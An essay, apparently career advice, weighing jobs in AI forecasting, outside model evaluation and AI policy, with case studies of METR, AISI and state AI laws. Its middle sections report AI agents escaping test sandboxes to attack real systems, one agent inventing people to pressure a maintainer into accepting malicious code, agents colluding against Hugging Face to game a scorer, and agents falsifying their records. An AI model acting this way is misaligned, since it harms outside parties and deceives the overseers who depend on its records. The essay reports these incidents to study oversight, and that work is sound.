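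A measurement can mislead sceptics too. In a 2025 METR experiment, programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. Many people took this as proof that AI programming was hype. In a follow-up the next year, METR estimated that the tools now made programmers about 20% faster.

Forecasting is still useful, because people who ignore forecasters make their own guesses anyway, usually without writing them down or checking them later. But a forecaster who never publishes a range, or never grades old predictions, is more likely to do harm.

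### What developers already know

People who defend this work often say that it can't help AI companies much, because the companies already know how fast they are moving. They also have unreleased models that outsiders can't test. OpenAI, for example, measures how often its AI agents complete real research tasks on their own. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it reports that their success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. OpenAI could have kept these figures private, and it wants the law to make every AI lab publish such figures. If companies already know this much about their own progress, publication mostly helps everyone else catch up with what they know.

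This argument is a good answer to the worry that OpenAI will learn something about itself from a chart, but a weaker one for investors and new competitors, who don't have the internal figures and may learn from the chart that the field is worth entering. It also doesn't cover research into why one company is moving faster than another. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying the company, and Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report because competitors could have used it to speed up their own work.

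A forecaster could avoid the publicity by working privately for a government. Officials could then prepare for fast progress without exciting investors. But they could also use a private forecast to justify a secret race, and no outsider could tell them if it was wrong. Naam and Marcus could criticise METR's chart only because METR had published it. Private work seems safest when the forecast contains dangerous details, such as which missing step would let a small group build a weapon with AI.

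### Choosing the funder, the audience and what to publish

A candidate can learn a lot about a forecasting job's risk of harm by asking who funds it. METR accepts free computing time from AI companies but no money. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does AI safety research, says in *We are committed to transparency* that it takes at most 10% of its revenue from AI developers and has turned down contracts that limited its right to publish. Epoch's page lists no such cap. Most of Epoch's money comes from donations, including nearly $48 million from Coefficient Giving since 2022. This makes Epoch less dependent on OpenAI but more dependent on Coefficient Giving, which Anthropic's executives may help to fund.

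Who receives the work matters about as much as who pays for it. A regulator who learns that AI is about to become much better at hacking can warn hospitals and banks, while a hedge fund can only trade on the same forecast. Epoch says it prefers clients who make important decisions about AI, especially in government, and projects whose results it can publish. For someone who builds benchmarks, it also matters who will own the problems and how often the owner can use them. If one AI company gets unlimited private use, the job is close to capabilities work, even at a nonprofit.

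The way a forecaster publishes a result can also make it harder to misuse. METR could show the much lower line for 80% success beside the well-known one for 50%, and make the range around each estimate as prominent as the estimate. METR has already started to measure more of what AI does badly. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, adds longer tasks and tasks that need judgement. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Investors who see that result beside the rising line can better judge what their money would buy.

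## Testing and auditing AI companies from outside

Besides measuring trends, METR tests individual models, looks for holes in AI companies' safeguards and investigates accidents. The engineer would do similar work at METR or at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). This work includes evaluation, which means testing what a model can do or tends to do, and auditing, which means checking a company's safety practices, such as whether its staff would notice an AI agent disobeying them.

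Jobs testing and auditing AI companies from outside look safer than jobs at those companies, because outsiders are freer to report bad news and don't have to make anything more capable. 80,000 Hours thinks people outside frontier companies run less risk of doing harm, or of slipping into views they wouldn't endorse, though they have less access to the technology. But testing carries its own risks. In 2026, several safety tests ended with AI models breaking into real computers.

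### One evaluation, from access to release

In early 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 before OpenAI released it.

1. Access. OpenAI let the evaluators use early versions of the model. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's early work with AI companies as informal pilots. The companies gave it some access that the public didn't have, and free computing, but METR had no formal agreement that guaranteed access.
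2. Test. The evaluators checked whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new computers, get hold of money and avoid being shut down. It did badly.
3. Report. OpenAI published a summary in its own document about GPT-4. The summary included a warning that the evaluators would need to test the final version, and do some training of their own, before they could judge its risky abilities reliably.
4. Release. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, before they had done those experiments.

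An evaluator could reduce the risk at any of these stages. She can insist on testing the version the company will release. She may find a danger the company's own staff missed. She can warn a government or the public in her report, and the company can hold the model back until it has fixed the problem.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that a government evaluator found security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and that OpenAI fixed them. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. In September 2026, AISI publicly reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carries out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

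There seems to be no public case of a frontier company postponing a release because of an outside evaluator's result, though it may have happened privately. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), that evaluations can feed into a cycle of testing and fixing before a company decides whether to release a model, but a candidate shouldn't take the job expecting to stop a launch.

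Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which makes their tests less rigorous. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

### What a pass shows

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes a test result as a lower bound, meaning that the model can do at least what it did in the test. If a model fails a dangerous task, it may be harmless, or the evaluator may have given it the wrong tools.

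Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that it's very hard to make sure test results mean much outside the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, thinks evaluations are getting less accurate as AI systems become more complex. A model may also behave well only because it's being watched. Anthropic wants its outside evaluators to be able to spot a model faking good behaviour, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

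Even a fairly good test can do harm if people trust it too much. Suppose one new model in ten is dangerous, and that a dangerous model always does harm unless the company takes precautions, which work 70% of the time. With precautions and no testing, the chance of harm is 3%. Now suppose an outside test catches 60% of dangerous models, and the company drops its precautions whenever a model passes. Out of every hundred new models, the test misses four dangerous ones, so the chance of harm rises to 4%. The test would have to catch more than 70% of dangerous models to reduce the risk at this company. If the company kept its precautions after a pass, the same 60% test would cut the chance of harm to 1.2%.

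People have trusted outside evaluators too much before. In 2024 *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* complained that many people in AI safety thought METR regularly got access to models before release. METR seemed to have had no special access after testing GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023, and it issued a clarification partly to correct this belief. An evaluator's reputation can evidently reassure people about models it never tested, though nobody has shown that this mistake led to a dangerous release.

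Evaluators can state the limits of their work, as they did with GPT-4, and this helps people who read the whole report. It doesn't help much if a company's advertisement mentions the test but leaves out the warning, so an evaluator should try to agree with the company beforehand on how it may describe her results.

### Does testing help the developer?

To find out what a model can do, an evaluator has to get its best performance, for example by giving it better tools, clearer instructions or more attempts. Evaluators call this elicitation. Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of hacking problems at first and 50% after a month of elicitation. If the evaluator reports 20%, the company will underestimate the danger, but if she reports 50% and shares her methods, the company may use them to build a better product.

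An outside evaluator's elicitation could help a frontier company improve its models, but for most evaluators this risk is probably small. A frontier company has far more people improving its models than a nonprofit has testing them, and an evaluator can publish a result without explaining how she got it. There seems to be no documented case of an outside evaluator's elicitation noticeably speeding up a frontier company. The risk is greater if she gives the company a benchmark it can repeatedly use as a target. Fixing flaws that testers find also makes a product easier to sell, as it presumably did with ChatGPT Agent, but few people would prefer that OpenAI had left the flaws in.

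Some assessors do work that is harder to tell apart from the developer's own. In November 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire, which studies what happens inside AI models, as one of its outside assessors. Goodfire will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Someone who debugs training runs there should ask Expert 6's questions about capabilities work, even if she was hired as an assessor.

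### Who pays, and who can see what

An evaluator that depends on an AI company may go easy on it. Anthropic directly pays the consulting firm Accenture, which it chose as its first embedded evaluator, meaning one whose staff work inside the company it assesses. The two firms have also run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argues that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may still do honest work, but it has more to lose from a harsh report than METR, which takes no payment.

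Refusing fees doesn't make METR fully independent, because it can't do much without access. A company that dislikes one report can give METR less access next time. The company can also control which of its staff the evaluators meet, and those staff may be afraid to talk.

In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI fired them because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this. Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones. If staff believe his account of the dismissals, evaluators will learn less from them, even if the account is wrong.

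There is no public proof that METR has ever softened a finding to keep its access, but the way it handles confidential evidence requires readers to trust it. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it noted that the report relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see, including internal tests and a survey of Anthropic's staff. METR had seen some of this evidence through other projects with Anthropic, and its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) tries to mark the conclusions that depend on it. Readers therefore know which conclusions they are taking on trust, but they can't check them.

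### The accidents of 2026

Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills for their developers, ran the tests that led to one group of accidents. Its simulated networks should have had no internet connection, but a configuration error left them connected. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Between April and July, three of the models broke into the real systems of three organisations.

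In the worst break-in, a model gained access to a database with several hundred rows of an organisation's live data. In another case, a model published harmful software, which ran on 15 real systems before the hosting website removed it. Anthropic didn't notice the break-ins until late July, when it reviewed 141,006 old test runs because OpenAI had admitted to a similar accident. The two affected organisations it had managed to reach hadn't noticed either.

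According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company stopped all cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found the first signs of the incidents, and promised closer monitoring and stricter checks on its suppliers. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a computer-generated summary, adds that Anthropic temporarily halted training.

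OpenAI (2026) reported much the same failure at Irregular. One of OpenAI's models broke into a real website because the site's address matched the name of a made-up target. Irregular found no damage beyond that site's own data, paused the tests and began writing guidance on running them safely. It also told OpenAI about related incidents involving other AI companies' models in the same environment.

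AISI deliberately gave the models it was testing internet access and switched off the filters that normally block misuse, because it wanted to see what they could do under the conditions a human attacker would have. In late July it ran one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, spread over 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

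In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm but admits in its *Incident Report* (2026) that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases. The activity began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed it on 28 July and stopped it within about an hour. AISI now requires a reason for every internet connection and is introducing monitoring that can block an agent during a test.

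The biggest accident happened in one of OpenAI's own tests in July, when about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate. Around 700 of them joined an attack that breached the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many of the agents had been working on impossible tasks, which encouraged them to look for ways to cheat. By late August, OpenAI had slowed its frontier development while it improved its safeguards, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

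### Bad practice or a bad job?

Careless practice explains most of this. Somebody should have been watching the tests and checking whether Irregular's networks were offline. AISI concedes that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It had also set up some tasks wrongly, so that the agent's only apparent way to succeed was to go beyond the task.

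The test settings seem to matter a great deal. Anthropic found break-ins in 6 of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, about one in 23,500. AISI found unsanctioned actions in about one run in 12. The tests differed, so the two organisations can't be fairly compared, but the results suggest that most of these tests can run without incident when agents have no easy route to the internet.

Still, the job brings some danger, because an evaluator who wants to know the worst a model could do has to remove the safeguards that usually prevent it. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the break-ins. A test can therefore be more dangerous than ordinary use, and a mistake that was harmless with last year's model may do harm with this year's. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that their agents will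 stay inside a test.

Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That view is convenient for Anthropic and only partly convincing, because the oldest of the three models kept attacking after recognising that the target was real, while the newest stopped. METR is also investigating these incidents.

AISI argues that it exists to uncover this kind of behaviour before more capable models are widely available. It learned something important, but the maintainer its agent tried to deceive had never agreed to take part in a test. An alarming disclosure can also work as an advertisement, and according to Pinsent Masons, some commentators suspected that the incidents were a stunt to show how powerful the models were. There is no evidence that they were.

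If outside evaluators stopped testing, companies would still test their own models, and the Hugging Face attack shows that this isn't safe either. The public would also hear less about the testing. I think the accidents are a strong reason not to join an evaluator that can't contain its tests, but only a weak reason to avoid working as an outside evaluator.

### What METR found out about Hugging Face

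OpenAI allowed three outsiders to investigate the attack: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They worked at OpenAI for six days and took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth around $400,000.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automatic scorer would mark their work, rather than to steal the answers. The agents knew that the attack was outside their task, but expected it to help the other agents. The investigators also found that about 7% of the agents whose records they had seen had falsified parts of those records, in small experiments meant to fool the scorer. People who rely on such records to supervise AI need to know that agents can tamper with them.

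The investigators got more records from OpenAI by pointing out what was missing. At first they had two days and records of about 285 agents. OpenAI invited them back twice, and they ended up with records of about 1,300 agents, which they believe cover over 90% of the relevant activity. They revised the report substantially each time.

But OpenAI also set narrow terms. The investigators could answer seven agreed questions, which didn't include how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far its security had failed or whether its planned fixes would help. They couldn't run the model that made up about 95% of the attackers. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of the terms, and its comments led to changes in emphasis and tone. The investigators stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they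 noted it. One removal they noted concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the main model.

There was also far too much material for the three investigators to read, so they had AI agents do much of the analysis. The agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The investigators warn that its summaries contained errors and may have been too favorable to the attackers, and that they couldn't rule out that it had lied.

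A reader's comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* accused OpenAI of demanding extremely restrictive terms and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The complaint is fair, but it is a weak argument for refusing the work, because without the three investigators the public would have had only OpenAI's version. Before the report came out, METR had already called for longer investigations that would also examine which training caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's fixes would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR accepts these could take weeks or months.

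### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in outside evaluators and give them the same kind of access as employees. Sam Altman quickly promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. By late November Anthropic had come much closer to keeping its promise.

In October Anthropic gave six METR researchers laptops, office space and internal tools similar to those its own risk teams use. Anthropic's employees can talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged information and the design of its models. METR can publish what it likes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can require METR to remove only information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks each removal was justified. But Infobae reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity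 nonprofit that does narrower reviews, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is a little too favorable to Anthropic, because its arrangement is voluntary, while a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. The table is based on Mowshowitz and on Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

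| Assessor | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR proposed; a second assessment isn't settled |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Four months; OpenAI selects the staff it can speak to |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's tests for unwanted behaviour | Six weeks; no publishing of results about internal-only models |
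| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal messages and only two seem able to interview employees. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can verify it independently. It can, however, report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

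OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to meet other staff (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). The three researchers OpenAI fired see the announcement as a retreat from Altman's promise. Mowshowitz agrees that the announcement falls well short of that promise, and notes that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. He is still glad about the agreements because he thinks the assessors are good and the questions are worth answering.

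That seems about right to me. Apollo's question is especially hard to study from outside. The danger is that OpenAI will describe four limited projects as a general inspection and people will believe it.

### Choosing a safer evaluator

An evaluation job is less likely to do harm if the evaluator has enough funding from sources other than the companies it tests, it can publish bad results, those results can change someone's decision, and the tests are securely contained.

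The engineer should ask what share of the evaluator's income comes from the companies it tests, and whether it sells them anything else. She should also consider her own financial ties. 80,000 Hours warns that evaluators may be wary of hiring people who have worked at a frontier company, especially if they still own a stake in it. If she wants to work for both an evaluator and a frontier company, starting at the evaluator may be easier.

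A right to publish is only useful if it covers unwelcome results. She could ask to see the clause that applies when a company objects to a finding, and ask whether the evaluator has ever given up a contract over such a clause. At AISI she should ask what happens when ministers object, since they may not want to embarrass a company that the government hopes will invest in Britain.

It's harder to find out whether a result can change anything. The best sign is that the company has said in advance what it would do, such as delay a release if the model can do a particular dangerous task. If the company has fixed the launch date, the test may still help it choose safeguards or warn a government. But if nobody would act differently after a bad result, the test can only reassure people or go wrong. OpenAI and Transluce plan to do a second assessment in early 2027, in which Transluce should learn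 how OpenAI's own alignment test results affect its release decisions.

She can do the most about the last feature. Before accepting, she should ask who checks that a test is offline, who watches while it runs, and who can stop it. After its accident, AISI published an update on its security changes and the work that remains, so it may well want someone with her skills. Building test environments that agents can't escape doesn't make a model more capable or give any company a clean result to advertise. It would also let her colleagues continue the tests that found the problems.

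## Government, policy and advocacy roles

The engineer's third offer, from the UK's AI Security Institute, is a government job. 80,000 Hours recommends the institute, its US counterpart and think tanks such as RAND as alternatives to frontier AI companies, and says they generally have fewer of the companies' downsides. But it thinks AI policy and strategy might be the riskiest field it recommends.

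A government adviser doesn't make AI more capable or need shares in the company she writes about. But if she gives bad advice, she can set back everyone else who wants safer AI.

### Why policy mistakes spread

Many people still doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe. 80,000 Hours warns that when experts disagree about a problem, people judge it by whoever is working on it. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, said he was earning money to give it away. After FTX collapsed and prosecutors charged him with fraud in 2022, the causes he had claimed to support suffered, including those whose staff had done nothing wrong.

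Policy staff also rarely find out whether they were right, whereas an engineer who breaks a website usually knows within minutes. If someone helps write a law to prevent AI catastrophes and ten years pass without a catastrophe, that could easily have happened even if the law were useless.

Policy work also has opponents. AI companies, start-ups, privacy groups, political parties and foreign governments want different rules, and any of them can use one campaigner's exaggeration to discredit other campaigners.

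### The Illinois audit law

In April 2026, OpenAI was backing an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have protected AI developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). To qualify, a developer only had to publish a safety plan and not have caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill and supported a rival one that made developers liable for some harms to children.

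Legislators then passed a third bill, SB 315, which both companies supported. WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* reports that OpenAI's head of global affairs now called the company's blanket support for SB 3444 an oversight and said the company had never supported the liability shield. The vote on SB 315 was 52 to 5 in the state senate and 110 to 0 in the house, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July.

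Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) sets out the details. The law covers developers that use more than 10^26 calculations to train a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also:

- publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally
- hire an independent auditor every year to check that they have complied with the law, and publish the report with sensitive parts removed
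- give staff an anonymous way to report problems

A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. Most of these duties already exist in California or New York, but the yearly audit, which starts in January 2028, is new. Fines can't exceed $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, so a later violation would cost even the smallest audited company at most 0.6% of its annual revenue.

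The audit checks whether a company keeps its own promises, not whether its models are safe, so a company that wants a clean report has a reason to promise less. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) supports the law but points out that companies make promises too vague to audit, such as "we may also solicit external expert input".

Megan Stokes of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a tech trade group, told Capitol News Illinois that she worries about the audit "being a security blanket", in a report carried by CBS News as *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*. Her group opposed the law, but false reassurance is a danger that evaluators also have to worry about.

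### When a weak law replaces a strong one

A legislator who has passed one AI law may not want to spend another year on a better one. A weak law can also directly override a stronger one.

Colorado is the clearest documented case of a state losing a strong law. Its 2024 AI Act, which dealt mainly with discrimination, drew lawsuits from Elon Musk's xAI and the US Justice Department. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement that relies on notifying people. The privacy group EPIC said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements" (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). But Colorado may still have better rules than if it had never passed the 2024 law, so the replacement doesn't show that the people who wrote the original did harm.

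SB 315 could meet a similar fate in Congress. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft federal law that would have blocked state AI rules for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Their next version, the FRONTIER Act, would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers for openness about risks, outside audits and incident reports, which are the main subjects of SB 315. A staffer who worked on the bill to get national safety rules could have helped to cancel the strongest state rules.

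In November Trahan released an outline that turns the federal rules into a floor, so states could keep stricter laws. Suppose the Illinois law lowers the danger by 5 points and a federal law would lower it by 3. A federal law that overrides the Illinois law would then raise the danger by 2 points, while a floor would preserve the full 5-point reduction. The federal law probably wouldn't make up the difference by reaching more companies, because there are few frontier developers and the Illinois law covers any of them that offer a frontier model in the state.

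Even if federal law set only a minimum standard, somebody would have to decide whether state or federal law was stricter. That wouldn't be obvious if, for example, Congress required safety tests and Illinois required audits. SB 315 already raises a similar problem, because it lets companies follow federal rules instead if a state agency considers them substantially equivalent. A lenient agency could accept weaker rules.

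SB 315 also stops Illinois cities from regulating AI themselves, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). It doesn't seem to have cancelled any stronger city law. Industry critics mostly complain that state laws get in the way of a single national standard. Daniel Didech, who sponsored SB 315 in the Illinois house, agrees that a strong federal law would be better than 50 different state ones, but says Washington hasn't acted.

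### When one party adopts the issue

If voters come to see AI safety as one party's cause, the other party may reject rules it would once have accepted. Nobody seems to have documented a case in which safety campaigners caused such a split.

The best-known fight of 2026 was between Republicans. Doug Fiefia, a state legislator in Utah, proposed an AI bill that required safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections. It passed a house committee without dissent. Then the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader, calling the bill "unfixable", and it failed. Four months later Fiefia beat a sitting senator in the Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Voters had other things to consider, but his position on AI didn't stop him from winning.

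Other votes suggest that AI safety isn't yet a partisan issue. Republicans co-sponsored SB 315, and in July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

That could change in 2027. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Trahan may go ahead with her stricter version of the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, according to a report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). An adviser to Trahan would have to choose between a stronger bill and one with Republican support. The stronger bill would still need the president's signature, and Republicans would have more reason to repeal it later. On the other hand, more than two dozen House members have joined a new AI safety caucus led by members of both parties.

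### Rules that suit the biggest companies

When California passed its frontier AI law in 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the law "risks squeezing out startups" and "entrenching the biggest players", Fortune (2025) reported. The firm invests in start-ups, so it has a financial interest in the matter.

The objection is weak against the California and Illinois laws, because their heaviest duties begin at $500 million in revenue. A smaller company that trains a frontier model has to describe it publicly and report serious incidents, but doesn't need an audit. Companies just above the threshold are still at some disadvantage. If the audit and paperwork cost $5 million a year, they would take 1% of revenue at a company with $500 million, compared with 0.01% at one with $50 billion. There seems to be no documented case of either law driving out a competitor.

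The objection is stronger against rules that cost more to follow, such as the strict security rules the engineer might help write. It also matters who supports a rule. 80,000 Hours thinks policy staff at AI companies often do useful work, but notes that they help write the rules for their own employer and its competitors.

Some proposals would concentrate power in government instead. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill with sponsors from both parties, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down the most powerful AI systems after a serious incident. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026). This power might be essential if an AI system escaped control, but a president could also use it to punish a company he disliked. The department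 would have to consult commerce and intelligence officials first, but they also work for the president.

### Arguing from the race with China

A researcher who can't interest an official in AI safety may find that he cares about China. She might then argue that America needs secure AI to win. He may agree with her about security and then oppose anything that slows American companies down.

Politicians do use the race this way. Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* reports that Donald Trump has said letting states regulate AI is too risky in a race with China. In May 2026 he cancelled the signing of an executive order because he didn't want to make America less competitive, though in June he signed one that set up voluntary government reviews of new frontier models. But there is no good evidence that he got the argument from people who worry about AI safety, and companies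 that want fewer rules have their own reasons to make it.

Limits on chip sales are harder to judge. Members of both US parties want to permanently ban sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. A ban could slow China's AI development and leave more time for safety work, or it could persuade China's government that America is trying to dominate it. Someone who supports the ban for safety reasons will be working with people who support it because they see China as a rival, and she can't control which argument the public hears.

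Someone in a policy role can at least choose which argument to make. She can argue that an AI system could escape the control of whichever country builds it, which gives officials a reason to be careful that doesn't depend on China losing.

### What would show that the Illinois law helped

Nobody can yet say whether SB 315 has reduced the danger from AI, because it takes effect in January 2027 and its audits start a year later.

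- An auditor finds that a company has broken its safety plan, and the company changes what it does.
- The plans become more specific. Anyone can test this by saving today's plans, counting the promises an auditor could check, and counting again in 2028.
- The state learns about a dangerous incident that the company would otherwise have kept quiet.

The third may happen less often than the law's supporters hope. Most of the incidents that developers must report within 72 hours involve death, injury or a full catastrophe. The AI break-ins of summer 2026 would probably have counted only if a model had deceived its developer in a way that showed a much greater risk of catastrophe.

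If the plans become vaguer, or companies advertise a clean audit as proof that their models are safe, the law may have done harm.

The quality of the auditors will matter too. TechNet, another industry group, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to the Springfield Business Journal. California has already passed a law that creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, CIO Dive reports. It has also passed SB 813, which sets up a voluntary scheme for independent organisations to assess AI systems. Senator McNerney's office, which promoted SB 813, says these organisations will have to show suitable expertise. Although companies can ignore the scheme, Illinois could borrow its standards.

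### Four policy jobs compared

Policy jobs differ in how many people a mistake could affect and how easily somebody could correct it.

| Job | Who a mistake could affect | How easily someone could correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical adviser in a government institute | A few officials at first | Easily, until the advice becomes law |
| Legislative staffer | Everyone the law covers | Easily in a draft, with difficulty after the vote |
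| Think-tank researcher | Officials and journalists who use the work | Fairly easily, though people may go on quoting the old version |
| Public campaigner | Possibly millions of people | With great difficulty |

A technical adviser can have more influence than the table suggests if others copy a number she recommends. The threshold of 10^26 calculations appears in the laws of California, New York and Illinois, in Fiefia's bill and in the FRONTIER Act. If models below the threshold become dangerous, none of these rules will cover them.

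A legislative staffer often has very little time to review a bill. On 21 May the Illinois senate received the fourth amendment to SB 315, adopted it and passed the bill. Bills written quickly can also have gaps. Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. As introduced, the bill probably wouldn't have covered that attack, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems that a company offers to others. A staffer who understands AI could do a lot of good by noticing such a gap before the vote.

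A think-tank researcher can usually ask colleagues to read her work before it is published, and officials can decide whether to follow her advice. The main risk is that someone quotes the alarming part of a report without the caveats.

Campaigners have the least protection against doing harm by accident. 80,000 Hours warns that a media campaign can give millions of people their first impression of a subject, and that journalists tend to repeat earlier coverage. A beginner who publicises a dangerous use of AI to prompt safeguards against it might also alert people who want to try it.

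### A junior post or a new campaign

Suppose one of the policy proposals the engineer writes in her first year contains a serious mistake. At the UK institute, her manager and several officials would read the proposal before a minister did. If they catch four out of five serious mistakes, there is a 20% chance that this one reaches the minister. If she starts her own campaign, an AI company's lobbyists may be the first to spot the mistake, after she has published it.

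The unilateralist's curse is less of a worry in an existing post than in a new campaign. Someone in a junior post can also leave without ending the work, whereas a founder who changes her mind has to consider her staff, donors and public position.

She would give up a lot of influence in return. She couldn't choose her subject or freely criticise the government, and ministers could ignore her. If she spends one to three years learning the field first, she might also be too late. Fiefia, arguing against a three-year block on state laws, said that "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He plans to bring his bill back in 2027, and Congress may pass its own rules before a new recruit has much say.

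Joining an existing advocacy group would be a reasonable compromise. The Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that supported SB 315, already knows which legislators to talk to and what they have rejected. A newcomer there could work on next year's bills and have somebody check her drafts. She would still have to ask whether informed people outside the group think its plans are harmful.

80,000 Hours says the institute's lower pay makes recruiting harder, so it may struggle to find another engineer as good if she turns the job down. Her absence would probably matter less at a company with hundreds of applicants.

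### Leaving policy to the companies

People who campaign for AI laws reply that staying out of policy can also do harm. AI companies will keep lobbying whether or not anyone else takes part. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project told WIRED that without outside auditors, the companies "grade their own homework". StateScoop reports that Pritzker defended the Illinois law by saying states have a responsibility to protect people when the federal government won't.

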